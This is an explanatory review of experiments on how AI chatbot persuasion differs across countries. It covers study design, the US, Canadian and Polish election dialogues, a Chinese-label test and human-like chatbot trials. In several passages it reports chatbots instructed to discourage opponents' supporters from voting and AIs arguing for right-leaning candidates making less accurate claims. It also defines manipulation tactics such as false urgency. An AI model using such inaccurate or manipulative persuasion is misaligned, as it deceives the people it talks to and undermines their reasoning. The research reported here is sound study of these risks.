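# Cross-national differences in the effects of AI persuasion

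## What these studies measure and what a comparison of countries requires

AI persuasion differs across countries when a conversation with an AI system changes what people believe or do more in one country than in another. The systems are large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which produce text in reply to text. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Rogiers, Noels and colleagues, 2024) lists politics, marketing, public health, e-commerce and charitable giving as areas where such systems already persuade about as well as humans, or better.

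Developers tend to release a model in many countries at once, but researchers mostly test its persuasive power on people in one or two. A safety team that measures a ten-point shift in British opinion therefore doesn't know whether to expect a similar, smaller or larger shift in India or Brazil. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study in the United States, Britain and India, concluded that results from one region may not generalise to others. Judging this conclusion takes care because "persuasiveness" can mean several different quantities, some of which can differ between countries even when the AI's influence is the same.

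### How a typical experiment works

The British experiments in Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, follow the usual pattern. Paid online survey-takers first rate how far they agree with statements about a political issue, from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a treatment or control group. The treatment group chats with a model instructed to argue for a fixed position, for two to ten turns (the average was seven turns and nine minutes), and then rates the statements again. The control group gives the same ratings without a persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the treatment group's average final rating minus the control group's.

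The control group is needed because people's answers can change even when no AI tries to persuade them. When asked a second time, some people think harder, some place the slider carelessly, and a news story may break halfway through the fieldwork. These changes happen in both groups, so subtracting one group's average from the other's removes them. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in age, politics, trust in technology and everything else, including things nobody thought to ask about. If participants could choose whether to talk to the AI, those who did would probably be people who already liked and trusted it.

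Studies differ in what the control group does. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, had theirs chat with ChatGPT about a neutral subject. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, showed theirs an unrelated video, and the DeepMind researchers had theirs read one-sided information cards. These choices can change the measured effect substantially. In *The levers of political persuasion*, a 200-word persuasive message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points, and a conversation with the same model moved it by a further 3.6. The conversation's effect was therefore about 10.5 points relative to people who saw nothing persuasive, but only 3.6 points relative to people who had read the message. Studies in two countries could report these two numbers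 solely because their control groups differed.

The outcome a study measures matters just as much. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) criticize most of the literature for equating persuasion with short-term attitude change, measured by surveys before and after a conversation. Some researchers also measure attitudes again weeks later. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect of a GPT-4o conversation remained after a month, and Chen and colleagues found that a shift of 0.363 on a five-point scale shrank to 0.206 after five weeks.

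Other studies measure what people do. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) invited participants to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a chat on a neutral topic, a persuasive chat raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first of their two experiments and by 19.7 in the second. They found no sign that the models and prompts that shifted attitudes most also produced the most signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 experimental conditions in the first experiment and 0.18 across eight in the second. These correlations compare conditions within Britain, so they don't directly show how countries differ, but they are a good reason not to assume that AI gets more people to act in countries where it moves opinion further.

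### Persuasion, manipulation, propensity and efficacy

Akbulut and colleagues define persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Manipulation is persuasion that works by bypassing or weakening the person's capacity to reason, a distinction they take from a framework that Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues published in 2024. A chatbot that tells a customer about an investment fund's past returns and fees is persuading. If it invents a deadline for the offer, it is also manipulating, even if the fund is good or the customer doesn't buy, because the definition depends on the method and not the result.

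These studies can measure two things, propensity and efficacy. Propensity is how often a model uses manipulative tactics, whether or not they work. The DeepMind team calculate it as the share of the model's replies that contain at least one tactic from a fixed list, which includes appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and false urgency. Efficacy is how much people's beliefs or behaviour change after they talk to the model, compared with a control group. Researchers can measure propensity from the model's text alone, but they need human participants to measure efficacy.

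Efficacy also includes the effect of sound arguments, not only of manipulation. One conversation can contain a false deadline and three sound arguments, and researchers cannot tell from the participant's final rating which of them influenced it. Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" for this reason. A high efficacy figure in a country is therefore weak evidence that people there are easy to manipulate, since they may have found the arguments good. Countries could also differ in propensity, because a model's replies depend on what people type to it.

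### Outcome rates, treatment effects and interactions

Suppose researchers run the same petition experiment in two countries, with 1,000 people in each group. The figures are invented.

| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Signed after talking to the AI | 30% | 50% |
| Signed in the control group | 20% | 40% |
| Treatment effect | 10 points | 10 points |
| Odds ratio | 1.71 | 1.50 |

The outcome rate is the share of participants in a country who sign, for any reason. Across both groups together, it is 25% in country A and 45% in country B. The treatment effect is the difference in this rate between people who talked to the AI and comparable people who did not. It is ten percentage points in both countries. People in country B are more likely to sign with or without the AI, perhaps because petitions are more familiar there or participants are keener to oblige a researcher. A newspaper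 could truthfully report that half the people in country B signed after talking to the AI, against fewer than a third in country A, but this would mislead readers into thinking the AI was much more persuasive in B.

"The AI is more persuasive in country B" is therefore a claim about a difference between two treatment effects. Statisticians call this an interaction:

interaction = (treated in B − control in B) − (treated in A − control in A)

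In the example that is (50 − 40) − (30 − 20) = 0. Researchers often estimate the same thing with a regression:

outcome = a + b × AI + c × country + d × (AI × country)

Here "AI" is 1 for people who talked to the model and 0 for the control group, and "country" is 1 for B and 0 for A. With the figures above, a is 20 (the signing rate in A without the AI), b is 10 (what the AI adds in A), c is 20 (how much more often people in B sign without the AI) and d is 0. Comparing outcome rates between countries mixes c and d, and c can be large even when d is zero. Only d shows whether the AI works better in one country than in the other.

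Whether an effect differs between countries can also depend on whether it is measured in percentage points or as an odds ratio. The odds of signing are the number who sign divided by the number who don't, so in country A they are 30/70, or 0.43, with the AI and 20/80, or 0.25, without it. Dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.71, where 1 would mean no difference. The same calculation for country B gives 1.50. So the AI is equally persuasive in the two countries when measured in percentage points, but slightly less persuasive in B when measured by the odds ratio. Both results are correct, because percentage points measure how many extra people signed, while the odds ratio measures the factor by which the odds rose. When two countries start from different rates, the two measures will usually lead to different conclusions about whether there is an interaction. Anyone who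 claims that an effect differs between countries should therefore state the scale. Percentage points are usually more useful to someone worried about how many people a system will sway.

Interactions are also hard to detect. With 1,000 people in each group, the estimated effect in each country has a 95% margin of error of about four points. The difference between the two effects carries the uncertainty of all four groups, so its margin is close to six points. Suppose the estimated effect of the AI is five points in country A, which is statistically significant, and three in country B, which is not. The difference is two points with a margin of six, so the data are quite compatible with equal effects or a larger effect in B, and they don't show that the AI works in A and fails in B. As a rule of thumb, detecting a difference between two countries as large as the average effect takes about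 four times as many people as detecting the average effect itself, and detecting a difference half that size takes about sixteen times as many.

Within one country, researchers routinely test for effect modifiers, which are characteristics that make an effect larger or smaller. In their experiments on expert persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues tested 14 characteristics of the listener and found that two altered the AI's advantage over human persuaders. The advantage was 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 at the 75th, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to move. Prior knowledge of the issue mattered less (7.0 points against 5.4). Both modifiers complicate comparisons between countries. If Poles start out more sceptical of a proposal than Canadians do, the AI may shift Polish opinion further for that reason alone, and Canadians with the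 same starting opinions would have moved just as far. The pattern may reverse for behaviour. In the petition experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects on attitudes were concentrated among people who did not yet support the cause, and the effects on behaviour among people who did.

A sound comparison needs the same model and instructions, random assignment within each country, the same kind of control group, the same outcome, and enough people to estimate how the effect differs between countries. The topic is the hardest thing to hold constant. A statement about British planning law means little in Delhi, so researchers substitute a local issue, and then topic and country change together. In the expert-persuader experiments, the AI's advantage ranged from 3.0 to 9.6 points across ten issues, all of them British. Changing the topic could easily produce a gap of several points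 between two countries, even if people in both respond to AI in the same way.

### Who has taken part

The largest experiments come from Britain. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues report a total sample of 76,977, all UK adults. The petition experiments drew on 14,779 UK adults, and the comparison with expert persuaders on 6,923 people across four studies, three about UK policy issues and one about donations to Save the Children. The American experiments are smaller. Chen and colleagues had a sample of 10,417 for their work on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports a study with 1,242 US participants and a follow-up with another 559. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence reveals flaws in major theories of political persuasion* (2026) describes two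 experiments on political messages with nearly 3,700 US adults. Samples of this size give quite precise estimates of the average effect in Britain or the United States, but they don't help estimate d for India or Nigeria, and neither would a larger British sample.

Nobody seems to have published a count of AI persuasion studies by country. The closest is *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), which pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants, mostly from the United States. Hölbling and colleagues describe the evidence as overwhelmingly "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic). On average, they found no significant difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans. Results varied a great deal between studies, and they examined the model, the conversation format and the topic as possible explanations.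 They also recorded each study's country, but there was little variation in country to analyse. They included only studies that compared AI directly with human persuaders, and searched only for papers in English up to May 2025. The seven studies are therefore a small part of the field, and the search would miss work published in Hindi, Chinese or Portuguese.

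## Political persuasion experiments in several countries

The best comparison of AI persuasion across electorates is *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025), in which Lin, Czarnek and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate before the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 Canadian federal and Polish presidential elections. The effect on candidate preference was about three and a half times as large in Canada and Poland as in the United States. Chance doesn't explain this gap, but nationality may not either, since the same team found a much larger effect among Americans when the subject was a Massachusetts ballot measure.

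The procedure was similar in all three countries. Participants rated their preference between the two main candidates on a scale from 0 (strongly for one) to 100 (strongly for the other). They chose the policy issue that mattered most to them from a list of 17 to 19, then wrote a few sentences on why it mattered and what they thought of the candidates' positions. Half of the Americans chose a personal quality instead, such as integrity or competence. A computer randomly assigned each person to an AI that supported one of the candidates. It also gave the AI the person's answers so that it could tailor its arguments. After the chat, which took the Americans about eight minutes, participants rated the candidates again.

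| | United States | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | Harris, Trump | Carney, Poilievre | Trzaskowski, Nawrocki |
| People who finished | 2,306 | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| People behind the estimate below | 2,306 | 766 | 523 |
| Subject of the chat | policy or personal quality | policy | policy |
| Models | GPT-4o with web search | GPT, DeepSeek, Llama | GPT, DeepSeek |
| Gap in preference between the two AI groups (95% interval) | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) |

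The table covers only chatbots given the standard instructions. The Canadian and Polish estimates rest on fewer people because the researchers gave some chatbots in those countries different instructions, such as to argue without facts. The American participants came in roughly equal numbers from Prolific and CloudResearch Connect, two websites that pay people to take part in studies, and chatted with the AI between 22 August and 5 September 2024. The Polish participants chatted in Polish. Between 6% and 11% of participants in each country dropped out, and Lin and colleagues found no sign that dropout depended on which candidate the AI supported.

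### What the ten points measure

None of the election experiments had a control group that chatted about something neutral. The published effect is the gap between people who talked to one candidate's AI and people who talked to the other's. If higher ratings favour candidate A, the gap has two parts:

gap = (pro-A group − neutral group) + (neutral group − pro-B group)

The gap doesn't depend on how a neutral group would have answered. It is the combined effect of two AIs arguing for opposing candidates, so each AI contributed half of it on average, or about five points in Canada and Poland and one and a half in the United States. The changes from the first rating to the second are consistent with this. Canadians moved 4.6 points towards Carney after talking to the AI that supported him and 5.2 points towards Poilievre after talking to the AI that supported him. In Poland, both shifts were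 5.2 points.

This design is good for comparing countries. Anything that affects both groups in a country equally, such as Poles' liking for Trzaskowski, cancels out of the gap between them, as it would with an ordinary control group. Subtracting one country's gap from another's therefore estimates the interaction.

Canadians and Poles discussed only policy, so the fairest American comparison excludes conversations about personal qualities. Lin and colleagues' published regression implies a gap of about 3.8 points for American policy conversations and 1.9 for those about personal qualities. The Canadian effect exceeds the American policy effect by 6.2 points, with a 95% interval of roughly 3.5 to 9.0 if the two experiments are treated as independent. The Polish effect exceeds it by 6.1 points (2.7 to 9.6). The Canadian and Polish estimates are nearly identical, but with these sample sizes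 the true effects could differ by about four points in either direction.

### Votes, turnout and persistence

The researchers also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day. The table shows how many percentage points a candidate's own AI added to the candidate's vote, relative to the opponent's AI, with 95% intervals.

| | United States | Canada | Poland, first round | Poland, runoff |
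|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harris, Carney or Trzaskowski | 3.1 (1.7 to 4.4) | 8.4 (5.1 to 11.8) | 9.5 (4.5 to 14.4) | 11.4 (6.5 to 16.2) |
| Trump, Poilievre or Nawrocki | 2.2 (1.0 to 3.4) | 9.8 (6.7 to 12.9) | 6.3 (2.2 to 10.3) | 13.3 (8.1 to 18.4) |

The order of the countries is the same as before, which is reassuring because this question let voters name another candidate or say they would stay at home, rather than forcing them to choose between two people.

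In Poland, the top two candidates go to a runoff if nobody wins a majority in the first round, so the researchers asked about both rounds. Among the same people, after the same conversations, the effect for Nawrocki was 6.3 points on the first-round question and 13.3 on the runoff question. Someone who had warmed to Nawrocki could still prefer another candidate in the first round, but in the runoff the only alternative was Trzaskowski. A country's electoral system can therefore change the measured effect a good deal without any change in how persuadable its people are.

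Effects on intended turnout were less consistent across countries. In the United States, a candidate's supporters rated their likelihood of voting about two points higher after talking to that candidate's AI than after talking to the opponent's. In Canada, neither candidate's AI had a clear effect on intended turnout among supporters. In Poland, the effect was 4.4 points among Trzaskowski's supporters, while the estimate for Nawrocki's supporters was negative but not clearly different from zero. Most participants already rated their chance of voting at or near 100%, which left little room for an increase. The American and Canadian results are also not fully comparable, because the American AIs tried to talk the other candidate's supporters out of voting, while the Canadian AIs were told only not to encourage them to vote.

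Only the American participants took a follow-up survey, which 84% of them completed, on average 41 days later. Lin and colleagues estimate that 34% of the immediate change in candidate preference remained (95% interval 23% to 44%), or about a quarter if everyone who didn't return had gone back to their original view. These estimates come from checking whether people who moved more initially were still further from their starting point at follow-up. This method is sensitive, but it measures how long individual changes lasted, regardless of their cause. A direct comparison of the two AI groups at follow-up gave a similar share, 26%, but could not rule out that the effect on candidate preference had vanished. The experiments don't show whether the larger effects in Canada and Poland faded faster or slower.

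### What differed besides the country

In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the article, one referee was struck by the size of the gap between the United States and the other two countries, and suggested that the research design may have significantly affected the measurement. The referee also asked about polarisation and about the difference between two-party and multi-party systems.

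The choice of model seems the least likely explanation for the smaller American gap. Participants who talked to a GPT model showed a gap of 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland, both well above the American result from GPT-4o. Differences between models within Canada and within Poland were not statistically significant, although the confidence intervals were wide enough to include a difference of several points. The American system could also search the web for current information, which should have made it more persuasive if it had any effect.

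A more serious concern is that the AI's instructions differed between the countries. When an American participant supported the other candidate, the AI had to try both to win them over and to discourage them from voting. It could mention, for instance, that a single vote won't change the result. In Canada, the AI only had to win over an opponent's supporter. In their signed review, political communication researchers Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu pointed out that the American version could send a mixed message, with the AI praising Trump to a Harris supporter and then arguing against voting at all. In a three-round chat, arguments for abstaining also leave less room for arguments about the candidate. This probably lowered the American effect somewhat, but nobody has measured by how much.

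Participants' expectations of the chatbot could matter too. Nature Asia (2025), in its summary of the research, says that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them. But according to the supplement, at least in the American experiment, the researchers told people that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, and explained its real purpose only afterwards. People may well be less guarded with a chatbot they believe is neutral. If a later team in another country tells participants in advance that the AI will try to persuade them and finds a smaller effect, that warning could be the reason.

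The multi-party explanation fits the Polish data somewhat poorly. If having more parties to choose from made voters easier to persuade, one might expect a larger effect on the first-round question than on the runoff question, but the estimated effect was larger on the runoff question. The explanation could still be right, because years of multi-party politics might also leave voters less attached to any one party, and this would carry over into a runoff.

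### Did Americans already know too much about Trump?

In a draft quoted in the *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues suggest that further facts had less effect on American participants because they had probably already heard a great deal about Trump and, to a lesser extent, Harris. They present this as one possible explanation and ask for more research. If it is correct, Americans should be easier to persuade about subjects they know less well.

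The Massachusetts experiment allows a rough test. Shortly before the November 2024 election, 501 residents chatted with an AI about Question 4, a proposal to legalise and regulate certain psychedelic drugs. Participants rated their support from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers used three designs, depending on where people started:

| Starting view | Comparison | People | Effect (95% interval) |
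|---|---|---|---|
| Strong opponents (below 20) | AI arguing for "yes" against a neutral chat | 99 | 14.8 points towards yes (6.0 to 23.7) |
| In between (20 to 80) | AI arguing for "yes" against AI arguing for "no" | 193 | 22.7 points (17.0 to 28.5) |
| Strong supporters (above 80) | AI arguing for "no" against a neutral chat | 209 | 5.6 points towards no (2.3 to 8.9) |

In the neutral chats, the AI argued that cats are better than dogs.

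Like the election figures, the 22.7 points are a gap between two AIs. This gap is nearly eight times the American presidential effect and more than twice the Canadian and Polish ones. The comparison favors the ballot measure because the group contains only people without a strong view, while the presidential experiment included everyone. But a single AI moved even strong opponents by 14.8 points, whereas the two presidential AIs together produced a gap of 2.9. The result for strong supporters is less clear because the interval around their 5.6 points overlaps with the presidential one.

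Even with these reservations, the experiment is hard to reconcile with the idea that Americans as a people resist persuasion by AI. The shift that Chen and colleagues found among Americans on immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage would also be about nine points on a scale from 0 to 100, and Americans have heard a lot about these subjects and disagree on them along party lines. So the small effect in the presidential race seems to have more to do with the two candidates, or with how the researchers asked about them, than with the participants' nationality.

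It is harder to say whether familiarity is the reason. The explanation fits what happened when the researchers told the Canadian and Polish chatbots not to use facts. The gaps fell to about 4.2 points in Canada and 2.2 in Poland, close to what the American AIs achieved with facts, as one would expect if American voters had already heard those facts. Lin and colleagues also report in the *Peer Review File* that people who were more involved in politics consistently changed their views less, and such people have presumably heard more of the arguments.

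Loyalty would produce much the same pattern as knowledge. A fact about Trump may fail to move a voter because they already know it, or because no fact about him would change their mind. Americans did have firmer preferences to begin with. Their first ratings, together with the AI they talked to and the subject of the chat, accounted for 94% of the variation in their final ratings, compared with about 79% in both Canada and Poland. American ratings were also bunched towards the two ends of the scale, and someone who starts at 100 for Trump can't move any further towards him.

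This ceiling could account for a good part of the difference between countries. If every American participant had started at their own candidate's end of the scale, an AI arguing for that candidate could not have moved them further, and only the opposing AI would have had an effect. Assuming the two AIs were otherwise equally persuasive, the measured gap would then be half of what it would have been without the ceiling. Doubling the 3.8 points for American policy conversations gives 7.6, which is still below ten but no longer clearly different from it. The true correction must be smaller, because not every American was at an extreme and some Canadians and Poles were.

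The candidates provide only a weak test of whether voters' knowledge of a candidate limits how much an AI can persuade them. Carney had become Liberal leader only in March 2025 and Nawrocki had never held elected office, while Poilievre and Trzaskowski had been prominent for years. If such knowledge did limit persuasion, the AIs supporting the newcomers might have been expected to do better, but they did not. However, each conversation compared both candidates, so an AI supporting a familiar politician could still tell voters something new about his opponent. A better test would measure beforehand what people know about each candidate, or use the same American panel for a famous candidate and an obscure one.

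If familiarity or firm loyalty explains the difference, the United States is the unusual case in this set. Lin and colleagues warn in the draft against generalising broadly from American presidential politics. Someone who relied only on the presidential experiment would have greatly underestimated persuasion in Canada and Poland.

### Facts worked in all three countries, and the right's AI was less accurate in all three

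The size of the effect varied between countries, but the chatbots used much the same methods in each. Lin and colleagues had two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, rate each conversation for 27 persuasion strategies drawn from research on political campaigns and from an AI's suggestions. The chatbots were mostly polite and gave relevant facts and evidence. They made little use of techniques such as provoking anger or appealing to what other people think.

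The evidence from the United States that facts caused the persuasion is only correlational, but the researchers tested this experimentally in Canada and Poland. Forbidding the AI to use facts reduced the gap by 5.9 points in Canada (95% interval 2.5 to 9.3) and by 7.7 points in Poland (3.7 to 11.8). In Poland the researchers also removed personalisation in some conversations and gave the AI no advice on how to persuade in others. Neither change had a clear effect, although the intervals include a loss of about six points. Oddly, when the AI arguing for Nawrocki could not use facts, his own supporters moved 3.3 points towards his opponent.

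The referee who had asked about the gap between countries doubted that the no-facts instructions removed only facts. One version also banned critical thinking and reason-based persuasion, which the referee called "extremely lobotomizing". The strategy ratings partly support this doubt, since the restricted chatbots also asked fewer thought-provoking questions and anticipated fewer objections. The experiments show that an AI persuades less when it cannot make a concrete, reasoned case, but not how much of the loss comes from the missing facts themselves. The referee later accepted the revised article.

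In all three countries, the AIs supporting right-leaning candidates made less accurate claims than those supporting their opponents. A model from the AI search company Perplexity checked the chatbots' statements against the web and scored their accuracy from 0 to 100. In the United States, the pro-Trump AI scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris AI. The gap was only about 4.7 points in Canada and 6.3 in Poland, so a warning based on the American figure would greatly overstate the problem in those countries.

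To test whether the fact-checking model was biased against the right, Lin and colleagues showed 80 of its verdicts to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans. On average, the group agreed with every verdict. The researchers also compared the model's ratings of 207 news articles with those of professional fact-checkers and found a correlation of 0.79, higher than the professionals' agreement with one another. The group judged only statements from the American experiment, so the Canadian and Polish scores are less well supported. When the researchers gave 12 other language models the opening messages from the American experiment, all 12 argued less accurately for Trump than for Harris.

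Vargiu and Nai comment on these results in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (*Nature*, 2025), and Nature Asia quotes their concern that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'". However, inaccuracy did not seem to help the chatbots. Lin and colleagues found no association between a conversation's accuracy and how much it persuaded people, and the pro-Trump chatbot was no more persuasive than the pro-Harris one. They did not randomize accuracy, so this is weaker evidence than the no-facts experiments.

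### Why separate single-country studies cannot be lined up

Most studies of AI persuasion don't cover several countries, so a reader who wants to compare two countries usually has to compare results from different teams. The meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues suggests that such comparisons can be badly misleading. It found that the model, the design of the conversation and the subject area together accounted for about 82% of the variance between studies (the variation in results that sampling error doesn't explain). That leaves little for differences between countries to explain, but the figure is only a rough guide. With only seven studies, several characteristics together can fit the results closely by chance, and the countries varied too little for an effect of country to show up.

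The experiments by Lin and colleagues show how much the result can vary within one country. In Poland, changing the chatbot's instructions reduced the gap from 9.9 points to 2.2. In the United States, the gap was 1.9 points for conversations about a presidential candidate's personal qualities and 22.7 for conversations about psychedelics with people who had no strong view. Both ranges are wider than the roughly six-point difference between American and Canadian policy conversations. If a chatbot in Brazil moved opinion on pension reform by seven points, for example, researchers would need a matching experiment in Canada to tell whether Brazilians are easier or harder to persuade than Canadians.

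Similar results from two countries can also be misleading when they measure different things. The GPT-4.5 conversations in the large British experiments moved opinion by about 10.5 points compared with no persuasion. The Canadian election conversations produced a gap of 10.0 points, but that gap combines the effects of two AIs arguing for opposite sides. The effect of a single AI was therefore about twice as large in the British experiments. Even this difference is very weak evidence that Britons are easier to persuade than Canadians, because the British participants were judging policy statements and the Canadians were choosing between two party leaders.

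## Experiments on the AI's nationality, language and human-like manner

Countries usually differ in several ways at once, which makes comparisons between them hard to interpret. Other experiments vary only one feature of the AI that might matter more in some countries than in others, such as the nationality on its label or how human it seems. These experiments are a good way to test an explanation for a gap between countries, but they measure the gap itself only if researchers repeat them in each country. Much of this work also measures trust or writing style instead of persuasion.

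### An American model with a Chinese label

Most people outside the United States and China talk to chatbots made by foreign companies. If people give less weight to arguments from foreign AI, an American model should be less persuasive in India or Poland than in the United States, other things being equal. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models*, tested whether Americans who believed they were talking to a Chinese model gave its arguments less weight.

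The analysis covered 403 adults from a sample recruited to match the US population on age, sex and ethnicity. Each person read a description of a new model, either "DiscoveryAI" from an American company or "ZhengheAI" from a Chinese one, but everyone actually talked to GPT-4o. Participants first rated their agreement with one of two statements, either that some government surveillance is necessary for national security or that social media makes people stupid, on a six-step scale from 0 to 100 with no midpoint. GPT-4o then argued against the person's side for three rounds, and the person rated the statement again.

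On a scale where 100 means full agreement with the AI's side, the average rose from 25.4 to 35.8, or by 0.59 standard deviations (Cohen's d, where by convention 0.2 is small and 0.5 medium). The study had no control group without persuasion, so some of this rise may only be drift back towards the middle of the scale, which was always in the AI's direction. Such drift should affect both labels equally.

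The label made no detectable difference to how much people changed their views (F = 1.07, p = .302). A non-significant result doesn't show that two effects are equal, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out differences larger than d = 0.28 in either direction (p = .037). They chose that threshold as the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. The Bayes factor was 12, meaning the data were about 12 times more probable if the label had no effect than if it had one.

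Judging by the published figures, 0.28 corresponds to about five points on the 100-point scale, or half the average shift. The test therefore rules out the possibility that a Chinese label more than halves the AI's influence, but it couldn't be expected to rule out a reduction of a fifth. The evidence is also weaker for the political topic, where one would most expect national origin to matter. The Bayes factor for that topic was 3.5, compared with 14 for social media, and the equivalence tests for the separate topics were inconclusive.

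The conversations gave similar results. GPT-5.5, which was not shown the participants' labels, rated how far each of the 1,209 messages agreed with the statement. People's stated positions moved towards the AI at the same rate under both labels (d = 0.00), and this result also held under a stricter limit of 0.20. Only ten messages disparaged the AI or its origin, four to the "American" model and six to the "Chinese" one. People made fewer counter-arguments to the "Chinese" model (d = −0.23), contrary to the researchers' prediction, but this result did not survive correction for the number of tests.

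The message counts imply 181 people in the American group and 222 in the Chinese one, which is more uneven than random assignment usually produces. The researchers excluded 40 people who couldn't recall the AI's name or country after the chat. An American label may be easier to forget, and if so, the exclusions removed inattentive people mainly from the American group. Excluding only 40 people is unlikely to hide a large effect, but it could easily shift a small one.

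Participants did notice the label. Before the chat, they had less "human-like trust" in the "Chinese" model than in the American one, where human-like trust is the belief that a system is honest and cares about its users (d = 0.26). They trusted the competence of both models equally. The label therefore reduced one kind of trust without a detectable loss of persuasion, so how much people in a country trust AI may not predict how much it persuades them.

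This experiment measures the effect of a label among Americans by comparing those who saw one label with those who saw the other. The effect could be zero whether Americans are easy or hard to persuade, and it could be zero in the United States but large in India. Liu and colleagues lacked the time and money for a matching experiment in China, and even that would not show the effect in other countries. For example, a Pole who hears that a chatbot is American may react quite differently from an American who hears that it is Chinese.

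Liu and colleagues also changed only the label. A model that a Chinese company actually built might use different arguments, although Lin and colleagues found no significant difference between GPT and DeepSeek in their Canadian and Polish election experiments. Neither topic set American interests against Chinese ones, and a "Chinese" chatbot that argued about Taiwan could meet more resistance. Labels can matter in other settings. Liu and colleagues contrast their result with a 2026 experiment by DiGiuseppe and Robison, who found that a model persuades less when people think it has a partisan bias.

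### The same label test in three regions

An older experiment, *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues, 2022), tested in several populations whether people respond differently to advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human. Participants answered small puzzles, such as naming the period of a painting or deciding whether an online comment was sarcastic, then received advice and could revise their answers. Everyone received the same advice, but half saw it with a computer icon and half with a human one.

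In the United States, people changed their answers about paintings more often after "AI" advice than after "human" advice (52.3% against 46.0%). They changed their answers about sarcasm less often after "AI" advice (34.0% against 39.8%). Both results matched participants' beliefs about whether AI or humans would be better at the task.

The researchers then repeated these two tasks with about 200 people in Britain and about 200 in Asia. A one-standard-deviation increase in belief in the adviser raised the odds of changing an answer by about 28% in the United States, 24% in Britain and 11% in Asia. Vodrahalli and colleagues conclude that people use advice in much the same way in all three regions. This is reasonable for Britain, but the Asian sample was too small to rule out either no effect or an effect as large as the American one. "Asia" also combines countries that may well differ from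 one another. The advice was about questions with a right answer, where taking it is often sensible, so the results may not carry over to a chatbot with a political goal.

### A more human-like chatbot

Many safety researchers worry that people trust a chatbot too much when developers give it a human-like manner. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) tested this for Google Research in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*.

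In the first study, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with GPT-4o for about four minutes on everyday subjects such as food. The survey and chat were in a local language, such as Hindi in India and Portuguese in Brazil. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, participants rated the chatbot 3.98 on average across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The researchers did not vary the chatbot at this stage, so the gap is a difference in average ratings, not in the effect of a chatbot feature. Some of it may arise only because people in some countries choose higher numbers on survey scales.

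The experiment came next, with 2,400 people, 400 each in the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. The researchers changed two aspects of the chatbot independently, which gave four versions:

- **Design.** The human-like design had a human emoji and a local first name. It wrote informally, used emojis and varied its response time. The machine-like design had a robot emoji and replied at a steady speed in a neutral tone.
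- **Sociability.** The sociable chatbot showed warmth and empathy, asked personal follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

The human-like design alone raised the human-likeness rating by 0.20 points on the five-point scale, and sociability alone raised it by 0.18. Together they raised it by 0.39, about the sum of the separate effects.

Making the chatbot more human-like did not increase trust, which the researchers measured partly with a game. Participants received 100 points, worth real money, and could send any number of them to the AI. The points they sent tripled, and the AI decided how many to return. Across all six countries, people sent almost exactly the same amount to the most human-like chatbot as to the least (d = 0.002), and an equivalence test ruled out differences above 0.20. People engaged more with the human-like version (d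 = 0.25 on a measure taken from the chat logs). They may partly have been responding in kind, since that chatbot also wrote more, although it wasn't instructed to.

In Brazil, a human-like manner raised engagement, willingness to use the AI again, the sense that it could be a friend, and self-reported trust. In Japan, the version with a human-like design but an unsociable manner lowered self-reported trust, willingness to use the AI again and the sense of friendship. This version used slang and emojis but remained cool and factual, so the result does not show that Japanese users dislike human-like AI in general.

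These country results are much less certain than the pooled ones. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, enough to reliably detect effects of about d = 0.40 or larger. If the true effect on engagement were 0.25 in every country, a comparison of this size would be significant only about 40% of the time. It would therefore be unsurprising to find a significant effect in Brazil but not in Egypt, even if Brazilians and Egyptians responded identically. The effects in two countries would have to differ by about 0.56 for the study to detect the difference reliably.

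The study also made 108 comparisons (three versions against a baseline, on six outcomes in six countries), and about five of them would be significant by chance alone. The Brazilian results are harder to attribute to chance because several outcomes moved together, but the same people supplied all of those outcomes. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country analyses exploratory and warn against definitive conclusions about any one country. Their conclusion that the effects depend on culture is rather too strong given this warning.

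The manipulation also may not have worked in every country. The combined version clearly seemed more human in Brazil, Germany and the United States, but not in Egypt, India or Japan. If Indian participants barely noticed the difference, their results are weak evidence of how Indians respond to human-like AI.

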